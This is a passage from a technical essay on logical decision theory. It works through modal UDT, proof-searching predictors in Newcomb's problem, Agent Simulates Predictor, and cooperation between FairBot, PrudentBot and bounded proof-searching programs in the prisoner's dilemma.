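Her definition also does not fit the ideal agent for a technical reason. The definition covers Turing machines, whose outputs PA always proves, but modal UDT consults an oracle and is not a Turing machine. In Newcomb's problem with four listed payoffs, PA is too incomplete to prove that the agent one-boxes, so we can assume in PA that it two-boxes without contradiction.

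A program that runs on a real computer can apply a chicken rule only to proofs up to some length. PA then has no proof within that limit that the program avoids an action. But once the program halts, PA has a longer proof of what it did, so every other action contradicts the axioms. The alternatives look possible to such an agent only because it stopped searching when it did. Taylor's objection therefore has more force against a runnable version of the theory than against the ideal one.

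This defence of modal UDT undermines one reason for recommending it. If there are no genuine counterfactuals, nobody can recommend modal UDT on the ground that it computes them. The case for it has to rest on results, such as the theorem that it does as well as any other agent in fair problems once its axioms are strong enough. If there are genuine counterfactuals, the universe where action 1 really yields $10 shows that provable implication can get them wrong. On either view, modal UDT replaces FDT's question with one that can be settled by proofs in PA, and does not explain what FDT's question means.

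### Other constructions from arithmetic and proof

Several people have tried to build a better "what if" using the same tools. One construction uses formulas of arithmetic instead of programs to represent both the action and the payoff. In a game with the actions C and D, the agent-formula compares the payoffs that PA proves for C and D. If PA proved two different payoffs for C, it would prove that the agent does not take C. The construction rules out such a proof in the same way as the chicken rule. Because payoffs can be arbitrary numbers, the proofs need quantifiers and cannot be done in GL. The agent can handle a wider range of payoffs, but its "what if" is still provable implication.

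In February 2023, someone proposed a proof-theoretic solution to spurious counterfactuals for FDT, in which the agent threatens to do whatever it proves it will not do. Commenters pointed out that this was the chicken rule from 2011, and the proposal's author added a link to the earlier work. This independent rediscovery fits Benson-Tilsen's theorem that agents of this kind need the rule in order to be optimal, but the rule still has the odd consequences described above.

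More recently, *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander) objects that modal UDT behaves in a "weird" way and that modal agents act by default when a search fails. It proposes an agent that looks for proofs of "I should do this" and "I should do that" at the same time and acts on whichever it finds first. The first version did not work. One of its two conditions resembled the chicken rule in that the agent would defect if it found a proof that it cooperates. That could happen only if PA were inconsistent, so the agent either cooperated or ran forever.

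*Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a follow-up from December 3, reports an agent that can do both. It also identifies an advantage relevant to the examples above. If PA were inconsistent, a modal agent would still take one particular action, which is how the value at depth 0 comes to affect what PA proves about that action. With simultaneous search, the action would depend on the order of the proofs, so PA's inconsistency would no longer single out one action. The author found the agent's two conditions by a brute-force computer search and has no rationale for them. The conditions concern whether to cooperate with another player, and do not yet cover what an action would lead to in a universe like the one with the two bills.

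## Predictors that reason by proof

So far, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has run the agent's program. She could instead try to prove what the program will do. The opaque box is then full exactly when PA proves that the agent takes one box, so its contents depend on □a rather than on a.

The agent's action is still well defined. Modal UDT refers to the problem only inside its own boxes, so the fixed-point theorem gives exactly one solution. But this problem is not provably extensional, so the optimality theorem does not apply.

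### Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching predictor

The four payoffs now have these formulas:

| Payoff | What has to happen | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,001,000 | both boxes, opaque box full | ¬a ∧ □a |
| $1,000,000 | one box, opaque box full | a ∧ □a |
| $1,000 | both boxes, opaque box empty | ¬a ∧ ¬□a |
| $0 | one box, opaque box empty | a ∧ ¬□a |

Suppose that modal UDT tests one-boxing before two-boxing at each level. After simplification, it asks whether PA proves each of the following:

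1. One-boxing yields $1,001,000: ¬a
2. Two-boxing yields $1,001,000: ¬a → □a
3. One-boxing yields $1,000,000: a → □a
4. Two-boxing yields $1,000,000: a
5. One-boxing yields $1,000: ¬a
6. Two-boxing yields $1,000: ¬a → ¬□a
7. One-boxing yields $0: a → ¬□a
8. Two-boxing yields $0: a

| Depth | First question with a yes | Action | Opaque box | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
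| 1 | 2 | both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | 2 | both boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | one box | empty | $0 |
| 4 and later | none | default | empty | $0 or $1,000 |

One-boxing is paired with $1,000,000 at depth 0 and $0 at depth 3, while two-boxing is paired with $1,001,000 at depth 1 and $1,000 at depth 2. From depth 4 on, neither action implies the same payoff at every lower depth, so every search fails and the agent takes its default action.

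The agent gets $0 if the default is one-boxing and $1,000 if it is two-boxing. An agent that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000, because PA proves that it one-boxes. The calculation agrees with Fallenstein and Soares's program, which returned the default action. Stronger axioms do not help the agent, because if it searches in PA+n, the same sequence of actions starts n depths later and ends in the same default.

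The agent does worse if it tests two-boxing first. It then takes both boxes at depths 0 and 1 and one box at depth 2. From depth 3 on, the only implication it can prove is that one-boxing yields $0, so it takes one box and gets nothing, whatever its default. An agent that skipped the search for the worst payoff would avoid this, but would only fall back on its default.

Neither order can fill the box. Suppose PA proved that the agent one-boxes. It would then also prove, vacuously, that if the agent two-boxes, it gets $1,001,000. The agent would find that proof and take both boxes, so PA would have proved a falsehood. PA therefore never proves that this agent one-boxes. The implicit chicken rule, which helped the agent with the $10 bill, hurts it here because this predictor pays only agents whose one-boxing PA can prove.

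### Two problems that no modal agent can both win

One might hope that a better modal decision theory would do well against all such predictors. An example that Marcello Herreshoff helped to work out rules this out. It uses two problems, each with two actions and a prize:

- In the first problem, the agent wins the prize exactly when PA proves that it takes action 1.
- In the second problem, the agent wins the prize exactly when PA proves that it takes action 2.

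Each problem is easy on its own, since an agent that always takes the right action wins. But no modal decision theory wins both:

1. In any modal decision theory, the letters that describe the problem occur only inside □. If PA is inconsistent, every boxed formula is true, whatever the problem. The theory therefore takes the same action in both problems if □⊥ is true, and PA can prove this.
2. Suppose that the theory wins both prizes. PA then proves that it takes action 1 in the first problem and action 2 in the second, and so proves that the two actions differ.
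3. Together, these facts let PA prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA would then be inconsistent. So the theory wins at most one prize.

If modal UDT tests action 1 first, it wins the first problem but cannot win the second, because at depth 0 it takes whichever action it tests first, and PA proves only what holds at every depth. In fair problems, searching for proofs in PA+n for a large enough n always led to the best outcome. Here no value of n helps, because the agent's axioms do not affect what it does at depth 0.

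This is a more serious limit than the evil problems. An evil problem contains a copy of the theory it defeats, so a defender of that theory can call it contrived. These two problems contain no such copy, and the same pair defeats every modal decision theory.

### Giving the predictor stronger axioms

A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* asked whether the obstacle remains if the predictor searches for proofs in PA+100. The proof above then breaks down, because PA+100 proves that PA is consistent. The commenter thought that an agent could win both problems by taking one action if a proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. The commenter also suggested that, with N actions and one problem for each, some decision theory wins all N problems exactly when the predictor uses at least PA+(N−1).

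That is too optimistic for the two problems as they stand. At every depth up to 100, "PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 1" is vacuously true, and so is the same claim about action 2. Both problems therefore award the prize at these depths, and an agent that learns about a problem only through its outcomes takes the same action in both at depth 100. PA+100 proves only what holds at every depth from 100 onwards, so it cannot prove that the agent takes action 1 in one problem and action 2 in the other. The same argument applies to any PA+M.

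The commenter's design does work if the agent can tell the problems apart by something other than the prediction. Suppose the first problem offers a gold prize and the second a silver one, and the predictor searches in PA+1. Let the agent take action 1 if PA proves that it does not win silver, and action 2 otherwise. The first problem has no silver prize, so PA proves this and the agent always takes action 1. In the second problem, the agent takes action 1 at depth 0. But it also wins silver there, because the predictor's claim is vacuously true, so from depth 1 on the agent's proof search fails and it takes action 2. PA+1 can prove that the agent takes action 2, so the agent wins silver too. With a different prize for each problem, the same design works in PA+1 for any number of actions.

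### Escalating modal UDT

Ordinary modal UDT also cannot use the fact that its earlier searches failed, because PA never proves that a search for a PA proof fails. *Escalating* modal UDT strengthens its axioms after each failure. Its nth search uses PA+n, so it can use the earlier failures.

Patrick LaVictoire conjectured that this agent would do well against a predictor with still stronger axioms. Suppose that the predictor searches in PA+m, where m is larger than the number of searches the agent makes, and that the payoff depends in a simple way on what the agent does and what PA+m proves about it. The conjecture had two parts:

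- The predictor correctly predicts the agent's action.
- The agent takes the action that is best given that the predictor is correct.

Both parts are false. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives a counterexample to each, with m = 100. In both counterexamples, action 2 always pays $5.

In the first counterexample, action 1 pays $10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and nothing otherwise. The agent first looks for a proof that action 1 pays $10. This would require proving that if the agent takes action 1, then PA+100 proves the false statement that it takes action 2. The search fails, and the agent takes action 2 because that provably pays $5. Yet PA+100 does not prove that the agent takes action 2, because it cannot rule out its own inconsistency. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the agent takes action 2. The agent would then find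 its proof that action 1 pays $10 and take action 1. In the world-by-world calculation, the agent takes action 1 at every depth up to 101 and action 2 from depth 102 on, so PA+102 is the weakest theory in the series that proves the agent takes action 2.

In the second counterexample, action 1 pays nothing if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and $10 otherwise. Modal UDT failed the same problem, with PA in place of PA+100, in both orders of testing. To prove that action 1 pays $10, the agent would in effect have to prove that PA+100 is consistent, and its first search is too weak to do that. It takes action 2 and gets $5. The predictor is right about the agent this time, but an agent that always takes action 1 gets $10.

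Newcomb's problem is a counterexample to both parts. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box exactly when PA+100 proves that the agent one-boxes, and the escalating agent tests one-boxing first. The agent takes both boxes at depths 2 to 101 and one box at every later depth. In arithmetic, therefore, it takes one box, but PA+100 cannot prove this, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $0.

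Adding more consistency axioms cannot close the gap, because the agent's searches are partly about the predictor's own theory. The post suggests instead giving the predictor PA+Π₁, which is PA plus every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property", where a program can check the property for any given number. "No number codes a proof of this sentence" has that form, so whenever a search fails, PA+Π₁ can prove that it fails. Modal UDT's action depends only on which of its searches succeed, so PA+Π₁ can always predict it. However, no program can list these axioms, so the predictor needs a halting oracle to recognise them.

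### Agent Simulates Predictor

The predictors above are at least as good at finding proofs as the agent. In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a problem, *Agent Simulates Predictor* (ASP), in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor fills the opaque box if she expects the agent to one-box, but she can reason about the agent only in general terms. The agent can simulate her step by step, so it knows what is in the box before it chooses. It then has no reason to regard the contents as depending on its choice, and it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, so she leaves the opaque box empty. An agent too slow to simulate her might have received $1,000,000.

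Drescher distilled the problem from earlier discussions of bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma by Wei Dai and others. A commenter on *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* describes a game of this kind, in which a human and a UDT agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The human has heard that UDT agents are powerful predictors and writes 9. The agent simulates the human, sees the 9, and writes 1. The human gets $9 because only the agent can predict the other player.

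*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, by the LessWrong user orthonormal, turns the story into two precise cases. One player has stronger axioms and the other has more computing power. The first uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that every theorem of PA is true, but it can search only proofs up to a fixed length N. The second uses PA and can search proofs of any length.

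| | Agent | Predictor | Agent's choice | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, proofs up to length N | PA, all proofs | one box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, all proofs | ZFC, proofs up to length N | both boxes | $1,000 |

Both results rest on a lemma about programs that provably finish within a known time. ZFC can quickly prove this equivalence: such a program returns a given answer if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the program returns the answer, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. If the program returns the answer, PA can prove this by tracing the run step by step.

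In the first case, the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does, so the predictor is always right. The agent therefore finds no proof that either action yields $1,001,000, then proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and takes one box. Because the agent's search was finite, PA can verify it, so the predictor finds the proof and fills the box.

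In the second case, the lemma applies to the predictor, whose search is now the finite one:

1. Suppose that she fills the box. PA can trace her search and prove that the box is full, so it proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. The agent takes both boxes.
2. Suppose that she leaves it empty. PA can prove that too. It then proves that two-boxing yields $1,000 and proves no better payoff for either action, so the agent again takes both boxes.
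3. ZFC can carry out both arguments in a short proof. The predictor therefore proves that the agent takes both boxes, and leaves the box empty.

The second agent ends up reasoning like a causal decision theorist. It can work out the prediction without mentioning its own choice, so it treats the contents of the box as settled.

One commenter thought it might be right to two-box here. The agent reasons in PA, which cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent cannot rule out that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent, in which case the predictor could prove anything about it. This partly excuses two-boxing, but the commenter still worried that PA proves "if I one-box, I get $0" without also proving "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000". Proofs of both would at least have shown that the implications were vacuous.

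These agents search for proofs in ZFC only up to a limit, so they fall outside GL. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which builds on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives a version for modal UDT with no limit on proof length. One player searches in ZFC with an ordinary halting oracle. The other searches in PA+Π₁, which requires a stronger oracle but gives no reason to trust ZFC. The results are the same. The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 if it is the one searching in ZFC, but takes both and gets $1,000 if the predictor is. So the agent fails because it can find out what the predictor does but cannot prove that she is reliable, and not because of the time limits.

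### Deciding before knowing too much

Slepnev also studied a weak predictor who runs the agent instead of searching for proofs. She stops after N steps, and if the agent has not finished by then, she assumes it will take both boxes. An agent with a halting oracle does well if N is reasonably large. The oracle answers instantly, so the agent finishes after a few steps and the oracle can confirm that the predictor will see it one-box.

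Without an oracle, the agent's success depends on how briefly N can be described. If N is a large random number, the predictor's program has to contain it in full, which takes about log N bits, and any proof about the program must be at least that long. Searching all proofs of that length takes more than N steps, so the predictor stops before the agent finds its proof. If N has a short description, such as a triple exponential, the proof can be short too. An agent that keeps track of its own running time can then find the proof and one-box before the predictor stops. This agent controls both its output and its running time, but FDT's formula includes only the output.

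*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) applies a similar idea to logical inductors, which assign probabilities to unproved claims. A logical inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger axioms, so the distinction between stronger axioms and more computing power disappears, and only differences in computing time remain. Demski's agent runs its inductor briefly and uses the early probabilities to choose a policy, which determines how the agent will use everything it works out later. If this choice takes much less computation than the predictor has, she can follow the choice and respond to the policy. The agent does not yet know what she will do when it chooses, so it can still see that a policy of one-boxing leads to a full box. It commits to one-boxing and gets the $1,000,000, even though it could later simulate her.

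An agent using the same method pays in counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, as long as the digit is too hard to compute at the early stage. Demski nevertheless calls the method "just a dirty trick", because someone has to choose when the agent picks its policy. If the agent picks too early, its probabilities are still poor, and if it picks too late, it already knows what the predictor will do. The theory gives no guidance on how to choose a time in between.

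In the 2023 discussion *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, a defender of FDT at first thought that the theory one-boxes in ASP, then noticed that the predictor does not simulate the agent and decided to think again. The proponent of infra-Bayesianism proposed a repeated version, in which the predictor does a weak analysis of the agent before each round and fills the box only if this confirms that the agent will one-box. An agent that can choose how much to think could learn to think less and so become predictable. This works only if the part of the agent that makes this choice is simple enough for the predictor to analyse. The proponent thought a condition of this kind was unavoidable, since there must be some cutoff for what counts as a predictor. This seems right, because the agent has no reason to one-box if the predictor's guess has no connection with what the agent does.

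### Is the problem fair?

Losing at ASP is weak evidence against a decision theory if the problem is unfair in the way that a fine on modal UDT agents is unfair. Chris Leong raised this possibility in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* (2018). Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. Leong doubted that this defence covers ASP, where two agents that both one-box can fare differently if one is too complicated for the predictor to analyse.

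Slepnev agreed that ASP does not seem fair in spirit. He had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, which he considered basically equivalent: single-player games drawn as decision trees, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. ASP does not translate into any of them, and he had found no satisfactory class of fair problems for programs without oracles.

Others thought ASP was fair when viewed differently. One commenter imagined a long series of ASP problems in which the predictor is a logical inductor and both players can compute what happened in every earlier problem. The predictor eventually learns any consistent policy from the agent's record, whatever the agent's source code looks like, so only the policy matters. This answers Leong's worry, but it relies on a record that the predictor lacks in the original problem, where the only evidence is the agent's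 program.

The commenter who described the number game saw little point in calling ASP unfair. They argued that ASP captures something about real bargaining, and that we should look for the theory that does best on the problems we expect to face. Leong replied that real problems can be unfair too, and suspected that any theory that does well on ASP must do badly elsewhere. The commenter disagreed, arguing that if one theory does well on problems like ASP and another does well on the rest, a third could consist of identifying the kind of problem and then applying the right theory.

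For modal agents, the two prize problems show that this argument can fail. Each problem has a simple theory that wins it, but no modal theory wins both. To win both, an agent would have to tell the problems apart even at depth 0, which it cannot do because every boxed formula is true there. In ASP, the agent would have to recognise the problem using reasoning the predictor can follow, before working out the prediction. Demski's agent shows that this is possible if someone chooses the right moment for it to decide.

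## Games with other agents

In a game, the agent faces another player, which has its own payoffs and may also be searching for proofs. Slepnev said in the 2023 discussion that his provability-logic version of FDT cannot handle other agents. When two modal UDT agents play each other, their actions are still well defined, because each agent's formula refers to the other only inside □. One can test Slepnev's claim by calculating those actions.

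### Two modal UDT agents in a prisoner's dilemma

Take the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before: $3 for defecting against a cooperator, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and $0 for cooperating with a defector. Let a mean that the first agent cooperates and b that the second does. The letters are separate, so the encoding does not assume that the agents are alike. At each payoff, the first agent asks what PA proves about cooperating and about defecting. Its eight questions simplify to these formulas:

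| Payoff | "If I cooperate, I get this" | "If I defect, I get this" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3 | ¬a | a ∨ b |
| $2 | a → b | a |
| $1 | ¬a | ¬a → ¬b |
| $0 | a → ¬b | a |

The second agent's questions are the same with a and b exchanged.

Suppose both agents test cooperating before defecting at each payoff. At depth 0 every boxed formula is true, so both cooperate. At depth 1, a ∨ b holds at depth 0, the only lower depth, so each agent has a proof that defecting yields $3, and both defect. At depth 2, neither ¬a nor a ∨ b holds at both lower depths, but a → b does, because the agents have acted alike at each. Both therefore cooperate at depth 2 and at every later depth. In arithmetic they cooperate and get $2 each.

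If both test defecting first, they defect at depth 0 and cooperate from depth 1 on. In either case, the two agents satisfy the same pair of equations with the letters swapped, so by the uniqueness of fixed points PA proves that they act alike, even if they aren't encoded as twins.

Now suppose that the first agent tests cooperating before defecting, and the second does the reverse. They have the same payoffs, axioms and algorithm, and differ only in this order.

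| Depth | First agent's proof | First agent | Second agent's proof | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | cooperating yields $3 | cooperates | defecting yields $3 | defects |
| 1 | defecting yields $3 | defects | defecting yields $3 | defects |
| 2 | defecting yields $1 | defects | cooperating yields $3 | cooperates |
| 3 | cooperating yields $0 | cooperates | cooperating yields $0 | cooperates |
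| 4 and later | none | default | none | default |

By depth 4, all four combinations of actions have occurred at lower depths. No implication about either action holds at all of those depths, so both searches fail and both agents take their default actions. If the default is to defect, each gets $1. If they had listed their options in the same order, each would have got $2. Giving both agents the axioms of PA+n does not help, because the same sequence starts n depths later.

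A difference in axioms can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose both agents test cooperating first and defect by default, but the first searches for proofs in PA and the second in PA+1. At depths 0 to 3, the pairs of actions are cooperate–cooperate, defect–cooperate, defect–defect and cooperate–defect. From depth 4 on, the first agent finds no proof and defects by default. The second proves only that cooperating yields $0, and it cooperates because modal UDT uses its default only when it finds no proof. The agent with the stronger axioms therefore gets $0, while the other gets $3.

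At depth 0, PA is inconsistent and the other agent takes whichever action it tests first. An agent trying to prove what follows from its own action has to allow for this possibility, for the other agent's response to it, and so on at greater depths. It may therefore be unable to prove that its actions lead to anything, which is why the uniqueness theorem doesn't cover many universes with a second agent.

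Slepnev's claim therefore needs one qualification. Modal UDT can handle another proof-searching agent if PA can prove that the two act alike, but whether PA can prove this depends on features such as search order, which are unrelated to either agent's goals.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues got proof-searching players to cooperate much more reliably by writing rules specifically for the prisoner's dilemma. Let X(Y) mean that X cooperates with Y. Their two simplest players are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

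FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)

FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This follows from its rule as long as PA proves only truths.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do to each other. Each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, so one might expect both searches to fail. Slepnev first proved that they cooperate. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does:

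1. From the two programs, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. If PA proves A ∧ B, it proves each half. PA can verify this, so it proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Together, these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B. Both FairBots find the proof they need, and both cooperate.

The argument does not require the two programs to be identical. Earlier researchers, including Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz, had designed programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so one extra comment in the code would lead to mutual defection. FairBots can cooperate even when they differ in programming language and axioms. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one that searches in PA+1, because both theories contain everything the four steps require. In the calculation above, a smaller difference in axioms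 made a modal UDT agent lose its whole payoff.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn it another $1. PrudentBot corrects this by adding a second condition:

PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot))

The second condition is that PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The results are as follows:

| Payoff to | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
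| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot | $2 | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| PrudentBot | $3 | $1 | $2 | $2 |

PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot, but cooperates with FairBot, which defects against DefectBot. The additional axiom matters when PrudentBot plays itself. Proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that its search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. PA never proves that a search like this fails, but PA+1 does. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against its own copy.

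Barasz and colleagues also prove that a modal agent can't provably cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot unless it checks how its opponent acts towards some third party, such as DefectBot. Suppose that a modal agent checks only how its opponent acts towards it, and that PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. The agent therefore can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

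Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against CooperateBot to readers who may feel that a decent agent should repay it. Their example is a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate into something that puts the person in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks the person owes it anything in return. The example supports exploiting opponents that do not respond to predictions, and PrudentBot's second condition tests for such opponents.

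### Why the bots do not rescue the decision theory

Neither bot's formula contains a payoff. Suppose defecting against a cooperator pays $6 instead of $3. Two players who flipped a coin to decide which of them exploits the other would average $3 each, but two PrudentBots still cooperate and get $2. Someone who knew the original game chose mutual cooperation as the goal and wrote a rule that achieves it, whereas FDT is supposed to derive the action from the payoffs.

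FairBot is closely connected to modal UDT. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that definitions by Slepnev and James Payor are equivalent to the original one. Payor's agent cooperates if and only if PA proves "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates", or A ↔ □(□A → B). The two-step recipe for fixed points turns this into A ↔ □B, which is FairBot, and does the same to Slepnev's one-line agent from 2014, A ↔ □(A → B). Replacing the lamp with the other player's cooperation therefore turns the agent that presses buttons into FairBot.

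But that agent's only goal is to make the other player cooperate. A player in the prisoner's dilemma also cares whether it gets $3 or $2, and once modal UDT has the full list of payoffs, it can no longer cooperate with FairBot. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that the agent does, so for modal UDT the game has the same form as Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching predictor. As in that problem, PA never proves that the agent takes the rewarded action, so FairBot defects and the agent gets at most $1. PrudentBot also defects against it.

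One could try to make the bots' rules look more like a decision theory. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a reader called the test against DefectBot "a little hacked", since what matters is whether the opponent would still cooperate if the agent itself defected. The post's author suggested a version of PrudentBot that considers both of its own actions. It cooperates if PA proves that its provable cooperation leads the opponent to cooperate and that its provable defection leads the opponent to defect:

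A ↔ □(□A → B) ∧ □(□¬A → ¬B)

Against FairBot, this rule fails at depth 0. Every boxed formula is true there, so the agent "provably defects" while FairBot cooperates, and □¬A → ¬B is false. The second condition is then false at every later depth, and the agent defects. The underlying problem is that the proof needs PA to be consistent inside the simulated match as well as in the real one. The author noticed this and said it "seems fatal". Comparing the agent's own options therefore has the same problem as modal UDT. PrudentBot avoids this problem only because its designers chose a third party and an axiom that happen to work.

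Modal UDT could also choose a bot to play on its behalf. This works against a fixed bot that reads the chosen program and ignores whoever chose it. The payoff then depends only on the choice, so the problem is fair. The optimality theorem then implies that modal UDT picks the best bot on its list if its axioms are strong enough. Against FairBot, it could choose another FairBot and get $2.

The difficulty returns if both players choose this way. Suppose that each can send FairBot or DefectBot. Both get $2 if they both send FairBot, and $1 otherwise. Sending FairBot can never cost anything, so the choice looks easy. Let a and b now mean that the first and second agents send FairBot, and suppose that they list only these two payoffs. If both test the same bot first, both send FairBot. If the first tests FairBot first and the second tests DefectBot first, the calculation gives:

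| Depth | First agent sends | Second agent sends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | FairBot | DefectBot |
| 1 | DefectBot | FairBot |
| 2 and later | FairBot | DefectBot |

The second agent cannot prove that sending FairBot yields $2, because at depth 1 it sends FairBot but the first agent does not. It can prove that sending DefectBot yields $1, so it sends DefectBot, and both agents get $1. Choosing among good bots still requires each agent to predict the other.

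PrudentBot is not clearly the best choice, even for a designer. Barasz and colleagues show that whenever two modal agents behave differently towards some modal opponent, a third agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. TrollBot is contrived, but a simple delay can also prevent cooperation. WaitFairBot defects at every depth up to some number K, and after that cooperates if PA+K proves that its opponent does. If K is large enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection before it can tell WaitFairBot from DefectBot, and the two never cooperate. Barasz and colleagues left open whether modal agents have any useful standard of optimality. No modal theory wins both of the paired prize problems, which suggests that such a standard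 would have to be weak.

### Beyond the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is an easy game to design an agent for, because mutual cooperation is an obvious target. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition of a modal agent to any finite game. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and otherwise the second wins. When people submit modal agents to play this game for them, no equilibrium exists, even if they choose their agents at random.

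A modal agent's move stops changing at some depth. An opponent that plays, at each depth, whatever would have won at the depth before therefore wins at every later depth. This opponent is not itself a modal agent, but for any finite list of modal agents, a version that stops adapting at a late enough depth is a modal agent and beats them all. However a player randomises over modal agents, some finite list almost always contains the one it picks, so the other player can win with a probability as close to 1 as it likes. If the agents themselves can randomise, there is again an equilibrium, in which each ignores the other and plays heads half the time.

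The post also studies a prisoner's dilemma where the players earn more on average by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating, as in the $6 example. They can achieve the higher average payoff in equilibrium, but only by using agents that test their opponents against simpler agents, which test theirs against still simpler ones, with no limit on the number of layers. A commenter replied that modal combat was "increasingly deprecated" for reasons like these, and that decision theory with logical inductors looked more promising.

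In many games, the players would all gain from a deal but prefer different deals. Two players can try to agree using rules like FairBot's, where each accepts a deal if the other provably accepts it, but Barasz and colleagues note that this only turns the game into a bargaining problem. If each player insists on its own favourite deal, neither finds a proof that the other accepts, and both get what they would have got without a deal.

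Yudkowsky suggested a rule for such disagreements. Each agent decides which deal it considers fair and rejects any deal that gives the other agent more than the fair one would. Suppose that two agents can agree on $3 for the first and $2 for the second, on the reverse, or on a lottery over these two deals and getting nothing. Each thinks the deal that favours itself is fair, so each refuses to let the other have more than $2. The best deal that both accept gives each an average of $2. This wastes $1, but neither could have done better by exaggerating its claim, because the other agent's idea of fairness limits what it can get.

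To turn this into modal agents, Fallenstein suggested that both go through the possible deals in the same order. At the Nth deal, each agent that finds it acceptable searches for a proof in PA+N that the other will take it. The shared order ensures that both agents use the same theory for the same deal. Otherwise, one might have to prove in PA that a search in PA had failed, which is impossible. The method extends to more than two players.

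These bargaining agents use payoffs, so they come closer to a decision theory than PrudentBot does, but someone still has to supply the idea of fairness, the fallback outcome and the common order of deals. When both agents are generous enough to accept several good deals, the order can favour one side, so they could disagree about the order itself. Modal UDT agents that differed only in search order failed because they had no shared convention, which the bargaining agents assume.

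### Cooperation between programs that can run

All the players so far search for proofs without limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a bounded version of Löb's theorem for programs that have to stop. Critch's FairBotₖ checks every proof of up to k characters, cooperates if one shows that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs do against each other when k is very large, and that all of them at first either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

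Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose that a proof system proves, for all k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Critch's theorem states that the system then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough to leave room for proofs about proofs. Critch expects that in a well-designed system, the number of characters needed to verify a proof formally is roughly proportional to the proof's length. In that case, f(k) only needs to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

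Let p(k) mean that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy. FairBot's source code implies □ₖp(k) → p(k), so the theorem applies with f(k) = k, and the two programs cooperate for all large k. A single proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold, and applying it to a particular k adds only the roughly log k characters needed to write that number. The resulting proof therefore fits within k characters when k is large.

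Critch extends this to pairs of different programs. He calls an agent *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever it can prove its opponent's cooperation within a limit that includes an allowance for the length of the opponent's code. With a large enough allowance and large enough limits, any two G-fair agents cooperate, even if one can search much further than the other. The two programs could run in separate rooms and answer at the same moment, so neither answer causes the other, and a causal decision theorist would tell each to defect. But FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can win the $3 by defecting against FairBot. Under FDT, agents should take this kind of dependence into account, and here it holds between programs that always halt.

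The theorem is hard to apply in practice because checking every proof up to a given length takes time exponential in that length, and because the theorem guarantees that a threshold exists without giving its size. It also takes the rule "cooperate if you can prove that your opponent does" as given.

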